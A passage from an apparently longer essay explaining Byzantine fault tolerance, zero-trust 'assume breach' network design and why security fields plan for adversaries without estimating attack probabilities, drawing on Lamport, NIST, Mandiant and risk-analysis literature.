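In both case 1 and case 2, Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and a report of "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He cannot tell which of them is lying. Since he has to attack in case 1, he also attacks in case 2. Lieutenant 2 likewise receives the same messages in cases 2 and 3, so he retreats in both. So in case 2, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which breaks the first condition. Changing Lieutenant 1's rule so that he retreats in case 2 would make him disobey a loyal commander in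 case 1.

More rounds of messages do not help if the traitor lies consistently. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They cite the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

Settling for approximate agreement does not help either. Suppose three generals had a procedure for attacking within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander ordered. They could use it to solve the original problem. The commander would send "1:00" to mean attack and "2:00" to mean retreat. A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. Two loyal lieutenants' times could differ by at most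 ten minutes, so one could not decide to attack while the other decided to retreat. Since the original problem has no solution for three generals, no such procedure can exist. This matters for clocks, which only need to agree approximately.

More generally, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals when messages are oral. Suppose six generals had a procedure for coping with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six parts. If one of the three were a traitor, at most two of the six parts would be traitorous, and the procedure would still work. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so no such procedure exists. The same argument works for any *m*, with each of the three generals playing at most *m* parts.

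### How four generals do it

With four generals, one traitor is manageable. Lamport and colleagues call their procedure for this case OM(1), where OM stands for "oral message":

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants. A lieutenant who receives nothing counts that as "retreat".
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three values, one from the commander and two from his colleagues, and obeys the majority.

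Suppose first that Lieutenant 3 is a traitor and the commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 3 tells both of his colleagues that the order was to retreat. Now suppose instead that the commander is the traitor, and that he orders Lieutenants 1 and 3 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. The loyal lieutenants end up with these values:

| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | From the commander | From the other two lieutenants | Majority |
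|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat, attack | attack |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack, attack | attack |
| Commander | 3 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |

If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants outvote his lie. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully, so they count the same three values. The commander can influence which order wins, but he cannot make the lieutenants act differently from one another. The loyal lieutenants may never find out who the traitor was.

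The guarantee depends on the limit on the number of traitors. If both the commander and Lieutenant 3 are traitors, the commander can order Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 3 can then tell Lieutenant 1 that the commander ordered him to attack, and tell Lieutenant 2 that the commander ordered him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 counts two votes for attack and one for retreat, while Lieutenant 2 counts the reverse.

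To handle more traitors, the generals apply the procedure recursively. In OM(*m*), each lieutenant relays the order he received to the other lieutenants by acting as their commander in OM(*m* − 1). In OM(0), the commander only sends the order.

The proof that OM(*m*) works for 3*m* + 1 or more generals treats loyal and traitorous commanders separately. It assumes that OM(*m* − 1) works and shows that OM(*m*) then works too.

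If the commander is loyal, every lieutenant receives the same order. At most *m* of the 3*m* or more lieutenants are traitors, so most are loyal. The proof must still show that a loyal lieutenant's report arrives intact, even though the smaller group he reports to may contain all *m* traitors. Lamport and colleagues do this with a lemma stating that OM(*m*) correctly conveys a loyal commander's order whenever there are at most *k* traitors and more than 2*k* + *m* generals.

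If the commander is a traitor, at most *m* − 1 of the lieutenants are. There are at least 3*m* lieutenants, more than enough for OM(*m* − 1) to handle *m* − 1 traitors. Any two loyal lieutenants therefore agree on what every lieutenant reported, including the traitors, so they get the same result when they take the majority.

The number of messages grows quickly. With four generals and one traitor, the commander sends 3 messages and each of the three lieutenants sends 2, making 9. With seven generals and two traitors, the commander sends 6. Each of the six lieutenants then reports to 5 others, which adds 30 messages, and each recipient relays each report to the 4 remaining lieutenants, which adds 120, for a total of 156. (The formula that Lamport and colleagues give, (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *m* − 1) for *n* generals, counts only the last and largest round.) Ten generals need 3,609 messages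 to cope with three traitors. They can combine many of these into longer messages, but they cannot avoid the delay, because some orders have to pass through *m* lieutenants before they reach the last one. Fischer and Lynch showed that this is true of every solution.

### What the messages have to be like

A traitor may say anything, but the proof limits what he can do to other people's messages. It makes three assumptions:

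- Every message that a general sends arrives unaltered.
- The recipient knows who sent it.
- The recipient can tell when a message has failed to arrive.

Real equipment meets these assumptions only with some effort. A broken cable violates the first assumption, so designers have to count it as a failed processor. The second requires fixed lines between processors, since a switching network could also fail and misidentify who sent a message. The third requires a deadline for each message, which depends on a known maximum delay and synchronised clocks. Keeping clocks synchronised when some may be faulty is as hard as the generals' problem.

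Lamport and colleagues add a fourth assumption, that generals can sign their messages. Nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed message without detection, and anyone can check a signature. Three generals can now cope with one traitor, because the lieutenants can show each other the signed orders they received. If the commander signs an order to attack for Lieutenant 1 and an order to retreat for Lieutenant 2, the two orders together prove that he is a traitor. The lieutenants then follow a rule they agreed in advance, such as retreating when signed orders conflict. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor, Lieutenant 2 cannot produce a signed order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 attacks as ordered.

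With signatures, any number of generals can agree on an order, no matter how many are traitors. A computer that votes on its processors' results still needs more working processors than faulty ones, because a faulty majority would win the vote.

The last part of the paper explains how to build such a signature, which depends on the cause of the fault. For random malfunctions, the paper suggests a simple method. A processor multiplies its message by a secret odd number *K*, divides by *P*, a power of two, and uses the remainder as the signature. A broken processor without *K* in its memory would produce the right signature by chance about once in *P* attempts, or about once in 4.3 billion if *P* is 2³².

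This signature gives no protection against anyone who can do arithmetic. With *P* = 16 and *K* = 5, for example, the message 3 has the signature 15. An eavesdropper can multiply 15 by 11, chosen because 3 × 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. The product, 165, leaves a remainder of 5, which is the secret number. Lamport and colleagues therefore say that if the faulty processor is guided by a "malicious intelligence", such as a person trying to disrupt the system, designing the signature becomes a problem for cryptographers.

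A designer who uses oral messages does not have to decide whether faults will be random or malicious, because the proof covers both. With signed messages, the proof assumes that signatures are not forged. The designer has to make that assumption hold, and to do so needs to know whether faults will be random or malicious.

### Byzantine faults without traitors

Processors can read different inputs even when engineers connect them all to the same wire to prevent this. Lamport and colleagues pointed out in 1982 that a faulty unit could put a marginal signal on the wire, which some processors would interpret as 0 and others as 1. Something very similar later happened on the Space Shuttle.

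The Shuttle had four main computers, which received data from remote units over shared cables. At 12:12 GMT on 13 May 2008, while a shuttle was loading fuel for mission STS-124, computer 4 began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 also began to disagree with the rest. The last two computers diverged during troubleshooting, so all four disagreed. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, the cause was a cracked diode in one of the remote units, and none of the four computers was faulty.

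The crack ran across the path of the current, and as it opened, it turned the diode into a capacitor. Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* shows that the first bits of each message from the unit were then too weak to detect reliably. Whether a computer detected them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver, which varied with manufacturing tolerances, temperature and supply voltage. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver, so it missed bits first. The others began to miss them as the crack widened.

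In the story's terms, the remote unit was a traitorous commander and the four computers were loyal lieutenants. Four computers were enough to tolerate one such fault, according to NASA, but the designers had not written the fault-handling software correctly for this case. A similar fault had occurred in a laboratory decades earlier, when a technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data cable and set up a standing wave. The two computers connected where the wave was strong disagreed with the two connected where it was weak.

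Researchers in Sweden produced similar faults deliberately while testing TTP/C, a protocol designed for cars that steer and brake electronically. Each node on a TTP/C network transmits in its own time slot. *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol* (Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues, 2003) describes how they bombarded one node with heavy ions, which flipped bits at random inside its TTP-C1 chip. In networks of four and five nodes, faults in the irradiated node could disrupt nodes that were working correctly, and even the whole network.

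The most common cause was a message sent slightly too early or too late. A node accepts a message only if it arrives close enough to the expected time, for example within 20 ticks of the node's clock. No two clocks match exactly, so a badly timed message can be acceptable to one node and late for another. Sivencrona, Persson and Torin, in *A Membership Agreement Algorithm Detecting and Tolerating Asymmetric Timing Faults*, work through an example with five nodes:

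1. Node B, which is faulty, sends a message at a slightly wrong time. D and E accept it, while A and C reject it.
2. The protocol stops nodes from communicating if they have different records of which nodes are working. The network therefore splits into two groups, with B, D and E in one and A and C in the other.
3. A and C find that they are in the minority and stop transmitting, as the rules require.
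4. B stays in the majority, and the other nodes do not detect that it is faulty.

The protocol has thus silenced two good nodes and kept the bad one. NASA reports that in several tests the faulty node went on to divide the remaining nodes until the system failed. TTP/C included a clock synchronisation method that could tolerate Byzantine faults, but it depended on the service that tracks working nodes, and that service could not tolerate them.

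These tests showed that random damage can make a component send messages that different observers interpret differently, which some engineers had doubted. They don't measure how often such faults occur on the road, because the researchers deliberately irradiated an early version of the chip. Later versions added protection against flipped bits.

A Byzantine failure can also happen when no part is broken. While an Airbus A330 was landing at Taipei, all three of its primary flight control computers shut down, and the aircraft stopped 30 feet from the end of the runway. Each computer had two channels that checked each other. According to the Taiwanese investigators, the channels were not synchronised closely enough, so they read different input values and disagreed. The investigators reportedly described this as an unusual edge case. Driscoll and a colleague, Dewi Daniels, call it a Byzantine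 failure in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a 2021 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, and Driscoll says it was not the first on an A330.

### What the traitor is for

In a note on "The Byzantine Generals Problem", his 1982 paper with colleagues, Lamport explained that he wrote it mainly to give the problem its new name. He had noticed how much attention computer scientists gave to the dining philosophers puzzle, and concluded that the best way to publicise a problem was to tell a story. He first made the generals Albanian, because he thought no Albanians were likely to read the paper and object, but changed this after a colleague reminded him that some Albanians lived outside Albania.

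*The real Byzantine Generals*, by Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, tries to dispel a common belief that the Byzantine problem is a myth, and suggests that the human characters in earlier papers may have encouraged that belief. An engineer who takes the traitors literally may reasonably object that circuits do not plot, and conclude that there is nothing to defend against.

Imagining a traitor makes the proof general. To be sure that a system survives a broken component, the designer has to consider everything the component might do, and no list of possible failures is complete. Driscoll asks how many failure analyses consider what would happen if a diode turned into a capacitor. A designer can avoid making the list by imagining an opponent who knows the procedure and always chooses the most damaging message. If even this opponent cannot make the working components disagree, no accident within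 the same limits can either. The 1982 proof covered a cracked diode that sends an ambiguous signal, although nobody had to think of diodes to write it. Designers can therefore plan for a traitor without believing anything about anyone's intentions.

The proof applies only if at most *m* components fail, and believing that requires a separate reason. For SIFT, that reason was statistical. Wensley and colleagues assumed that hardware faults occur independently, so several processors were very unlikely to fail at once. They also planned to remove a failed processor before another one failed. Deliberate attacks do not have to be independent. An attacker who finds a flaw in software that all the processors share can take them all over at once, and the same concern applies when copies of one AI model vote on an answer. The theorem still holds in such a case, but it offers no protection because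 there are more than *m* traitors.

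## Assume breach: the intruder is already inside

SIFT's designers did not trust a processor just because it was on board the aircraft. People who ran office networks, by contrast, for a long time put a firewall between the company and the internet, checked anyone who wanted to come in, and let whoever passed move around freely. Under "assume breach", they design the network as if an intruder had already passed that check.

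### One check at the edge

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), issued by NIST as Special Publication 800-207, gives a practical reason for the older design. Early security technology was limited, and organisations got the most effect for their effort by enforcing their rules at a few large choke points. The document compares the result to an airport, where passengers go through security once and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Someone who smuggles a weapon past the checkpoint faces no further checks on the way to the gate.

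*No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) recalls a motto among security professionals that a network should be like an M&M, hard on the outside and soft in the middle. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the motto had become dangerous and used the case of Philip Cummings to show why.

Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the three big US credit bureaus, which gave him access to their clients' passwords. A criminal group offered him $60 per credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed for his partners kept downloading reports until 2002. The group stole about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million. None of the bureaus noticed the scheme. Ford Motor Credit Company, a customer of one of them, uncovered it after checking its bills and hearing from consumers whose identities the thieves had used.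 A firewall does little to stop this kind of theft, because the passwords are genuine.

### From the Jericho Forum to zero trust

The US Department of Defense worked on an early alternative called "black core", which moved protection from the perimeter to individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, began publicising a similar idea under the name *de-perimeterisation*. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace the inspiration for the idea to a booby-trapped cash canister that stains the banknotes inside it, so that the protection travels with the money. Microsoft summarises its approach as securing assets where they are, instead of trying to keep them all on one safe network.

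The Jericho Forum's eleven "commandments" of 2007 required devices to follow their security rules even on an untrusted network, and individual systems and data to protect themselves. Like Kerckhoffs, the Forum also rejected security through obscurity. It argued that companies were moving their data and staff outside the perimeter, so perimeter defenses protected less and less of what mattered. This argument did not depend on intruders being inside. By October 2013 the members considered it won, and Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced that their mission was accomplished.

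Kindervag argued that because an intruder might already be inside the network, security staff should assume that all traffic is a threat until they have verified it. Under this model, which he called *zero trust*, they should secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, give users only the access they need, and inspect and log all traffic. He thought most people failed to follow the popular slogan "trust but verify" because they trusted a great deal and verified very little.

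In a second report that year, *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA*, Kindervag (2010) wrote that the model treats trust as the wrong concept to apply to network traffic, without claiming that employees are untrustworthy. A data packet shows an address and a claimed identity, and neither reveals the sender's intentions.

Google began a similar project, BeyondCorp, after the intrusions of 2009, and EBSCO, a reference publisher, lists the company among the early adopters of zero trust. Microsoft called its own practice "assume breach." Resilient Cyber, a computer security newsletter, lists this as one of the three core principles of zero trust, along with explicit verification and least privilege. Balaouras writes in *Zero Trust security* that governments then began to require their own agencies to adopt the model. The White House budget office did so in 2022 with memorandum M-22-09.

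In the introduction to NIST's document, Rose and colleagues write that zero trust models "assume that an attacker is present in the environment", and their definition refers to "a network viewed as compromised". Their instruction to designers is more precise: "Assets should always act as if an attacker is present on the enterprise network". Because this rule is about conduct, an engineer can follow it while believing that the network is probably clean. In practice, it means authenticating every connection and encrypting all traffic, even inside the office. Rose and colleagues also specify what an attacker can do when staff work elsewhere. Those workers' devices should operate as if someone is monitoring all their traffic and may be altering it.

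### One stolen password in two networks

Suppose a firm has 300 laptops and 40 servers. Someone phones an accounts clerk, pretends to be from the IT help desk, and persuades her to give away her password and allow remote control of her laptop. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions, ranks such calls, known as voice phishing, as the second most common initial route in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), at 11%, behind the exploitation of software flaws at 32%.

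In a flat network, where any machine can contact any other, the intrusion might go like this:

1. The intruder signs in as the clerk. The firm checks her password once.
2. The intruder scans the network from her laptop and finds the other laptops, along with the servers that hold payroll, customer records and backups.
3. The IT department has set the same administrator password on every laptop. The intruder recovers it from the clerk's machine and tries it on others, until one of them yields the credentials of someone who administers the whole network.
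4. With those credentials, the intruder copies the customer records, deletes the backups and encrypts the servers.
5. The firm finds out from the ransom note. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers.

Now suppose that the firm has built its network on the assumption that someone like this is already inside.

It has *segmented* the network into small zones, with a gateway controlling what passes between them. The clerk's laptop can reach the gateway in front of the accounts software and little else, so a scan does not find the other laptops or the backup server. Segmentation limits where an intruder can go from a captured machine if the equipment enforces the boundaries. Kindervag complained that virtual LANs, a common way of dividing a network, were like the yellow line on a road: drivers are not supposed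 to cross it, but nothing stops them.

The firm also follows *least privilege*, giving each account only the access its owner's work requires. The clerk can read and enter invoices, but she cannot open payroll or customer records, and she has no administrator rights on her own laptop. This limits what an intruder can do with her account. To get the customer records, the intruder has to target one of the few people who can open them.

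Under the old design, the clerk's password was enough for the whole visit. In NIST's design, the firm checks each request for a resource with three components. A *policy enforcement point* holds the request. A *policy engine* decides whether to allow it, based on who is asking, the condition of the device, the time and the account's usual behaviour. A *policy administrator* then opens the connection or has the enforcement point refuse it. Permission to use one resource does not give access to another, and the engine can withdraw permission during a session.

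If the intruder has only the clerk's password and tries it from another computer, the engine can refuse because it has no record of the device. An intruder who controls her real laptop passes that test, and the engine can then refuse only unusual requests, such as one for ten thousand invoices at three in the morning. Per-request checks therefore limit the use of a stolen credential on an unfamiliar device or in an unusual way, but they offer little protection against an intruder who uses the clerk's laptop as she would. Rose and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example that someone with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to open the employee database.

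Logging limits how long an intruder can work unnoticed and helps an organisation establish afterwards what the intruder took, though it does not block anything itself. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, which is too soon for the most patient intruders. Mandiant found that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, had stayed for an average of 393 days. Some intruders also erase logs, so Mandiant advises sending copies to a central store immediately. An organisation without good records may have to assume the worst case and tell customers that the intruder could have taken all of its data.

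Rehearsed recovery limits how long the damage lasts. Ransomware groups now try to destroy backups before they demand money, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends keeping backups in storage that cannot be altered, apart from the company's main directory of user accounts. By practising a full restoration, the firm learns whether its backups work before it depends on them. Recovery cannot make stolen information secret again, including the invoices that the intruder copied.

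One phone call puts 340 machines at risk in the flat network, while in the second network the intruder gets some invoices and perhaps a few days of access to the accounts software.

Most of these measures have to be in place before the intruder arrives. Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the theft or extortion. According to Kutscher, the median time between the first group's entry and the handover to the second fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that waits for the first alarm before closing off parts of its network will usually be too late to prevent the handover.

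### How common breaches are

Cryptographers and the SIFT team had no figures for how often spies or inconsistent clocks occurred, but network defenders had records of the kind of breach they were assuming. Kindervag's first report listed 26 breaches by malicious insiders between January and June 2010, including one at Citigroup that affected 600,000 people. The list showed that such breaches happened regularly, in hospitals and police departments as well as banks, but it could not give a rate because it did not count organisations that had no breach.

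The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the survey with the Home Office. Researchers questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent UK businesses by size, sector and region, excluding sole traders.

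That number needs care, because the survey counts attempts as well as successes. A business whose staff received a fraudulent email is among the 43%, even if nobody opened it. About half of the affected businesses had experienced phishing and nothing else. The rarer categories are closer to what "assume breach" describes:

| Identified in the past 12 months | All businesses | Large businesses (250 or more staff) |
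|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% | 69% |
| Phishing | 38% | 63% |
| Impersonation of the organisation or its staff | 12% | 47% |
| Devices targeted with viruses or spyware | 7% | 23% |
| Devices targeted with ransomware | 1% | 7% |
| Outsiders gaining access to files or networks | 1% | 3% |

DSIT warns in its technical report that the survey may systematically underestimate the real level of breaches, because organisations can report only what they have noticed. Businesses that have suffered a serious incident may also be less willing to take part.

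Finding no sign of an intruder is weak evidence that a network is free of one. In Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours, intruders remained undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who obtain IT jobs under false pretences. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside body told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. Because Mandiant investigates organisations that already have a problem, its data cannot show what share of all organisations suffer an intrusion.

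Together, the two sources give a rough estimate of how often the assumption is literally true. If 3% of large businesses have an outsider in their files or network during a year, and each intrusion lasts 14 days, then about one large business in 870 has an intruder on an average day. If each lasts 122 days, the figure is one in 100. Intrusions that nobody ever detects would raise both figures by an unknown amount. Over ten years, a 3% annual chance gives a business about a 26% chance of at least one intrusion, if the years are independent.

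Breaches are common across organisations and over the lifetime of a network, and defenders knew this when they adopted "assume breach". Some of the case for the rule therefore rests on measured frequency, unlike the case for assuming that an enemy knows the cipher. On any given day, a particular company probably has no intruder of any known kind in its network. It still has to design for one, because it cannot rebuild the network on the day an intruder arrives and may not discover the intrusion for weeks.

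### Adoption and cost

Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defences while they gradually replaced older systems. Progress seems to have been slow. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes four stages of zero trust maturity, and Resilient Cyber puts most organisations between the lowest two. This is the judgement of a practitioner who has spent years working with federal agencies, and who gives no figures but does give specific reasons: old systems that cannot handle modern identity checks, flat networks not designed to be divided, tight budgets, and rivalry between departments.

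In DSIT's survey, 73% of businesses restrict administrator rights, about the same as the 74% that have a network firewall. Only 47% require two-factor authentication, in which a password alone is not enough to sign in. 30% monitor users' activity, and 25% have a formal plan for responding to an incident, although 76% of large businesses have one. These figures are a generous upper limit on adoption, since a firm could have all four measures and still run a flat network.

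Organisations that want to go further can consult NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a voluntary guide to example systems that the institute developed with 24 collaborators. They also have to sort through a lot of marketing. Balaouras, writing for Forrester, says that vendors' hype "sowed confusion" and left some security leaders wondering whether zero trust was more than a buzzword. This admission is notable because Forrester coined the term and has an interest in defending it.

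For a small firm, the expense can be hard to justify. One small health and social care business told DSIT's interviewers that it could not find "18 grand" for new computers. Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Even if new computers prevented a £4,000 loss every year, the business would need four and a half years to recover the £18,000. But these costs are the businesses' own estimates, and DSIT cautions that a survey of this size has difficulty capturing rare, very expensive incidents, which segmentation and recovery plans are mainly meant to contain.

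Zero trust also makes an organisation dependent on new components. If an attack or a cloud provider's mistake makes the policy engine or policy administrator unreachable, all work on the network can stop. Products from different suppliers often lack a common standard for exchanging data, so changing supplier may be extremely expensive.

Designers who assume an intruder is inside still decide, case by case, how much inconvenience a protection is worth. Rose and colleagues note that an organisation could cut a resource off from the network and let staff use it only from a connected terminal, but that in most cases this would be disproportionate and could keep people from doing their work. The Jericho Forum likewise advised against imposing high security on everything.

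### Why the breach has to be partial

Zero trust still requires an organisation to trust the policy engine and the policy administrator, because every connection depends on them. An intruder who controls them can admit anyone, and an employee with the right to configure them can do the same by mistake. Rose and colleagues recommend monitoring both components and logging every change to them, which works only if the intruder does not also control the monitoring and the logs. In the example of the accounts clerk, someone who controlled the policy engine, the log store and the backups would have defeated nearly all of the firm's precautions.

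Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 systematically targeted backups, the services that establish users' identities, and the software that manages virtual servers. Many companies run dozens of virtual servers on one physical machine, so an attacker who encrypts the underlying storage disables them all at once. Mandiant advises companies to plan for losing their entire identity system, and to keep an isolated environment in which they can clean and restore everything else. Such a plan allows for a much larger breach, but it works only if the intruder can't reach the isolated environment.

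Designers of Byzantine fault-tolerant systems limit the adversary to a stated number of faulty components. "Assume breach" sets no such limit, so designers have to decide which accounts and machines the intruder might hold, and which ones the defence cannot do without. If every laptop, server, log and backup is compromised, no arrangement of them will protect anything. The owner can only disconnect the network and build another from equipment the intruder has never touched.

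## Why these fields do not estimate the probability of hostility

Cryptographers, builders of flight computers and network defenders all plan for harmful behaviour without first working out how likely it is. They have five different reasons for this:

1. *Hostile parties are known to exist.* The designer has enough evidence of them elsewhere to plan for one here.
2. *The adversary responds to the defence.* A probability drawn from past attacks may stop being accurate once the defender acts on it.
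3. *The permitted failure rate is too small to measure.* No feasible amount of testing can show that a harmful behaviour is rare enough to ignore.
4. *One argument covers every behaviour.* If a proof holds whatever the adversary does, the designer needs no probabilities for the separate things it might do.
5. *The precaution is cheap beside the loss.* The designer would take it even if the danger were very unlikely.

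None of the three conventions relies on all five reasons, so a field's success with its convention is evidence only for the reasons that field relies on.

| Reason | Kerckhoffs's principle and later cryptography | Byzantine fault tolerance | Assume breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile parties are known to exist | Yes | No | Yes |
| The adversary responds to the defence | Yes | Only if the faults are deliberate | Yes |
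| The permitted failure rate is too small to measure | No | Yes | No |
| One argument covers every behaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
| The precaution is cheap beside the loss | Usually | Yes, in aircraft | Often, but not for every firm |

### Hostile parties are known to exist

Kerckhoffs could take it for granted that the French army had enemies, and network defenders know from surveys and investigators' reports that intruders regularly get into other people's networks. This knowledge is a rough judgement of likelihood, and it is often all a designer needs because a design serves many users over many years. If a manufacturer sells a million radios, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever being eavesdropped on, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is above 99.99%. The designer of the cipher can therefore plan for an eavesdropper without a better estimate for any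 particular radio.

The same evidence is much weaker when the question is about one individual. Every large city has burglars, so it makes sense to fit a lock, but their presence in the city is a poor reason to conclude that a particular lodger is a burglar.

### The adversary responds to the defence

A human attacker may respond to a defence by choosing another target, whereas a lightning rod on one house does not send lightning to the house next door. Suppose a defender has two targets, worth 10 and 6, and an attacker destroys any undefended target they strike. In the past, 90% of attacks hit the first target. If that continued with neither target defended, the average loss per attack would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6, or 9.6.

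The defender now protects the first target completely. If the old probabilities still held, nine attacks in ten would fail and the average loss would fall to 0.1 × 6, or 0.6. But an attacker who notices the defence and switches to the second target causes a loss of 6 every time, ten times the predicted average.

If the defender could protect only one target, the first was still the right choice, since protecting the second would have let the attacker cause a loss of 10. But the model overstates the saving from the defence, which is really 3.6 per attack, not 9. If the defence cost the equivalent of 5 per attack, a defender who trusted the model would buy it and end up worse off.

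The US Department of Homeland Security used a method of this kind to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. It multiplied threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the resulting loss), much as Biringer and Danneels do in their risk equation. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that the product can mislead because it ignores correlations between the three factors. He also objected that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added, and that the scores do not show how best to divide a budget.

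Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability gives the wrong expected loss when the two are correlated. For example, a warehouse holding goods worth 100 is unguarded on half of all nights, and a thief who watches the building comes on exactly those nights. Threat and vulnerability both average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of 25 per night. The actual expected loss is 50, because the thief always comes when the warehouse is unguarded.

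Cox proposed that the defender instead work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the defender best off after that response. In the two-target example, this method gives the correct loss of 6.

Two years later, a committee requested by Congress reached a similar view in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The committee examined six of the department's models and processes. It thought well of the models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which rest on extensive data and which analysts had checked against real events. For terrorism, it accepted organising the problem into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but found it inadequate to calculate risk by multiplying the three, because a choice that changes one also affects the others. The committee quoted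 Rasmussen, who warned in 1976 that a study of nuclear reactor risks had assumed failures were basically random, and that this assumption was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

The committee recommended that the department replace fixed probabilities with game theory, models of attackers and defenders, or Bayesian methods, which update a probability as new evidence arrives. It did not advise the department to stop estimating threats. The National Research Council therefore gives good support to the claim that attackers respond, but little to the claim that nobody can estimate what they will do.

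### Modelling the attacker's choice

Game theory can produce an attack probability without any record of past attacks. Suppose the defender of the two targets has a single guard, who can protect only one of them, and the attacker cannot see where the guard is. If the defender posts the guard at the first target 62.5% of the time, an attack on either target causes an average loss of 3.75:

- First target: 0.375 × 10 = 3.75
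- Second target: 0.625 × 6 = 3.75

The attacker gains nothing from knowing these odds, as in Shannon's comparison with games. The attacker's corresponding strategy is to strike the first target 37.5% of the time, far below the historical 90%. To calculate this figure, the analyst has to know what the attacker values and can see, and has to assume that there is an attacker.

Other analysts ask experts to estimate the probability of an attack. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) sets out a framework with a separate phase for assessing the likelihood of threats. Ezell and colleagues (2010) went further, arguing that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, and that in this respect judgements about terrorists do not differ fundamentally from judgements about natural hazards.

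Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that expert estimates of attack likelihood can mislead because attackers may respond to them. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look too hard. The attacker carries out the third instead, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker used it. An attacker who instead tries whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed would make any ranking correct, even a random one.

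Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if successful. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better option, so a conventional analysis puts the probability of B at 100%, and the defender spends everything on defending against it.

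But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The two defences then save the following numbers of lives on average:

- Defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Defending against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

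The probability of attack A has risen from zero to 40%, although the defender has learned nothing new about either attack. Brown and Cox therefore recommend that the defender consider every set of probabilities that the attacker's information might produce, and choose the defence with the smallest expected loss under the worst set.

They accept that analysts can model an attacker's choices with decision trees or game trees, provided the model includes what the attacker may learn. They are much more doubtful about expert judgement, citing research in which experts' probabilities for the actions of nations, combatants and political leaders were slightly less useful than random guesses. The committee that reviewed the Department of Homeland Security also criticised false precision. Officials had shown it a calculation, using made-up data for central Chicago, in which better protection raised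 an index built from expert scores from 52.48 to 68.78, which they described as a 31.06% fall in vulnerability. The committee noted that errors of 20% in each score could reverse the order of the two index values.

Game theory is therefore a good answer to the claim that attack probabilities are meaningless, but it does not restore the old method of estimating them from past frequencies. Both sides of this dispute take the attacker's existence as given, so the fact that adversaries respond is a reason to assume that an adversary would choose a damaging strategy, but not that one exists.

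### The permitted failure rate is too small to measure

SIFT's designers were dealing with hardware faults, which, unlike attackers, do not adapt to the defence. They had to keep failures below one in a billion hours and could not determine by testing whether a particular fault was that rare.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To find the largest *p* that a perfect record leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

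(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

*N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

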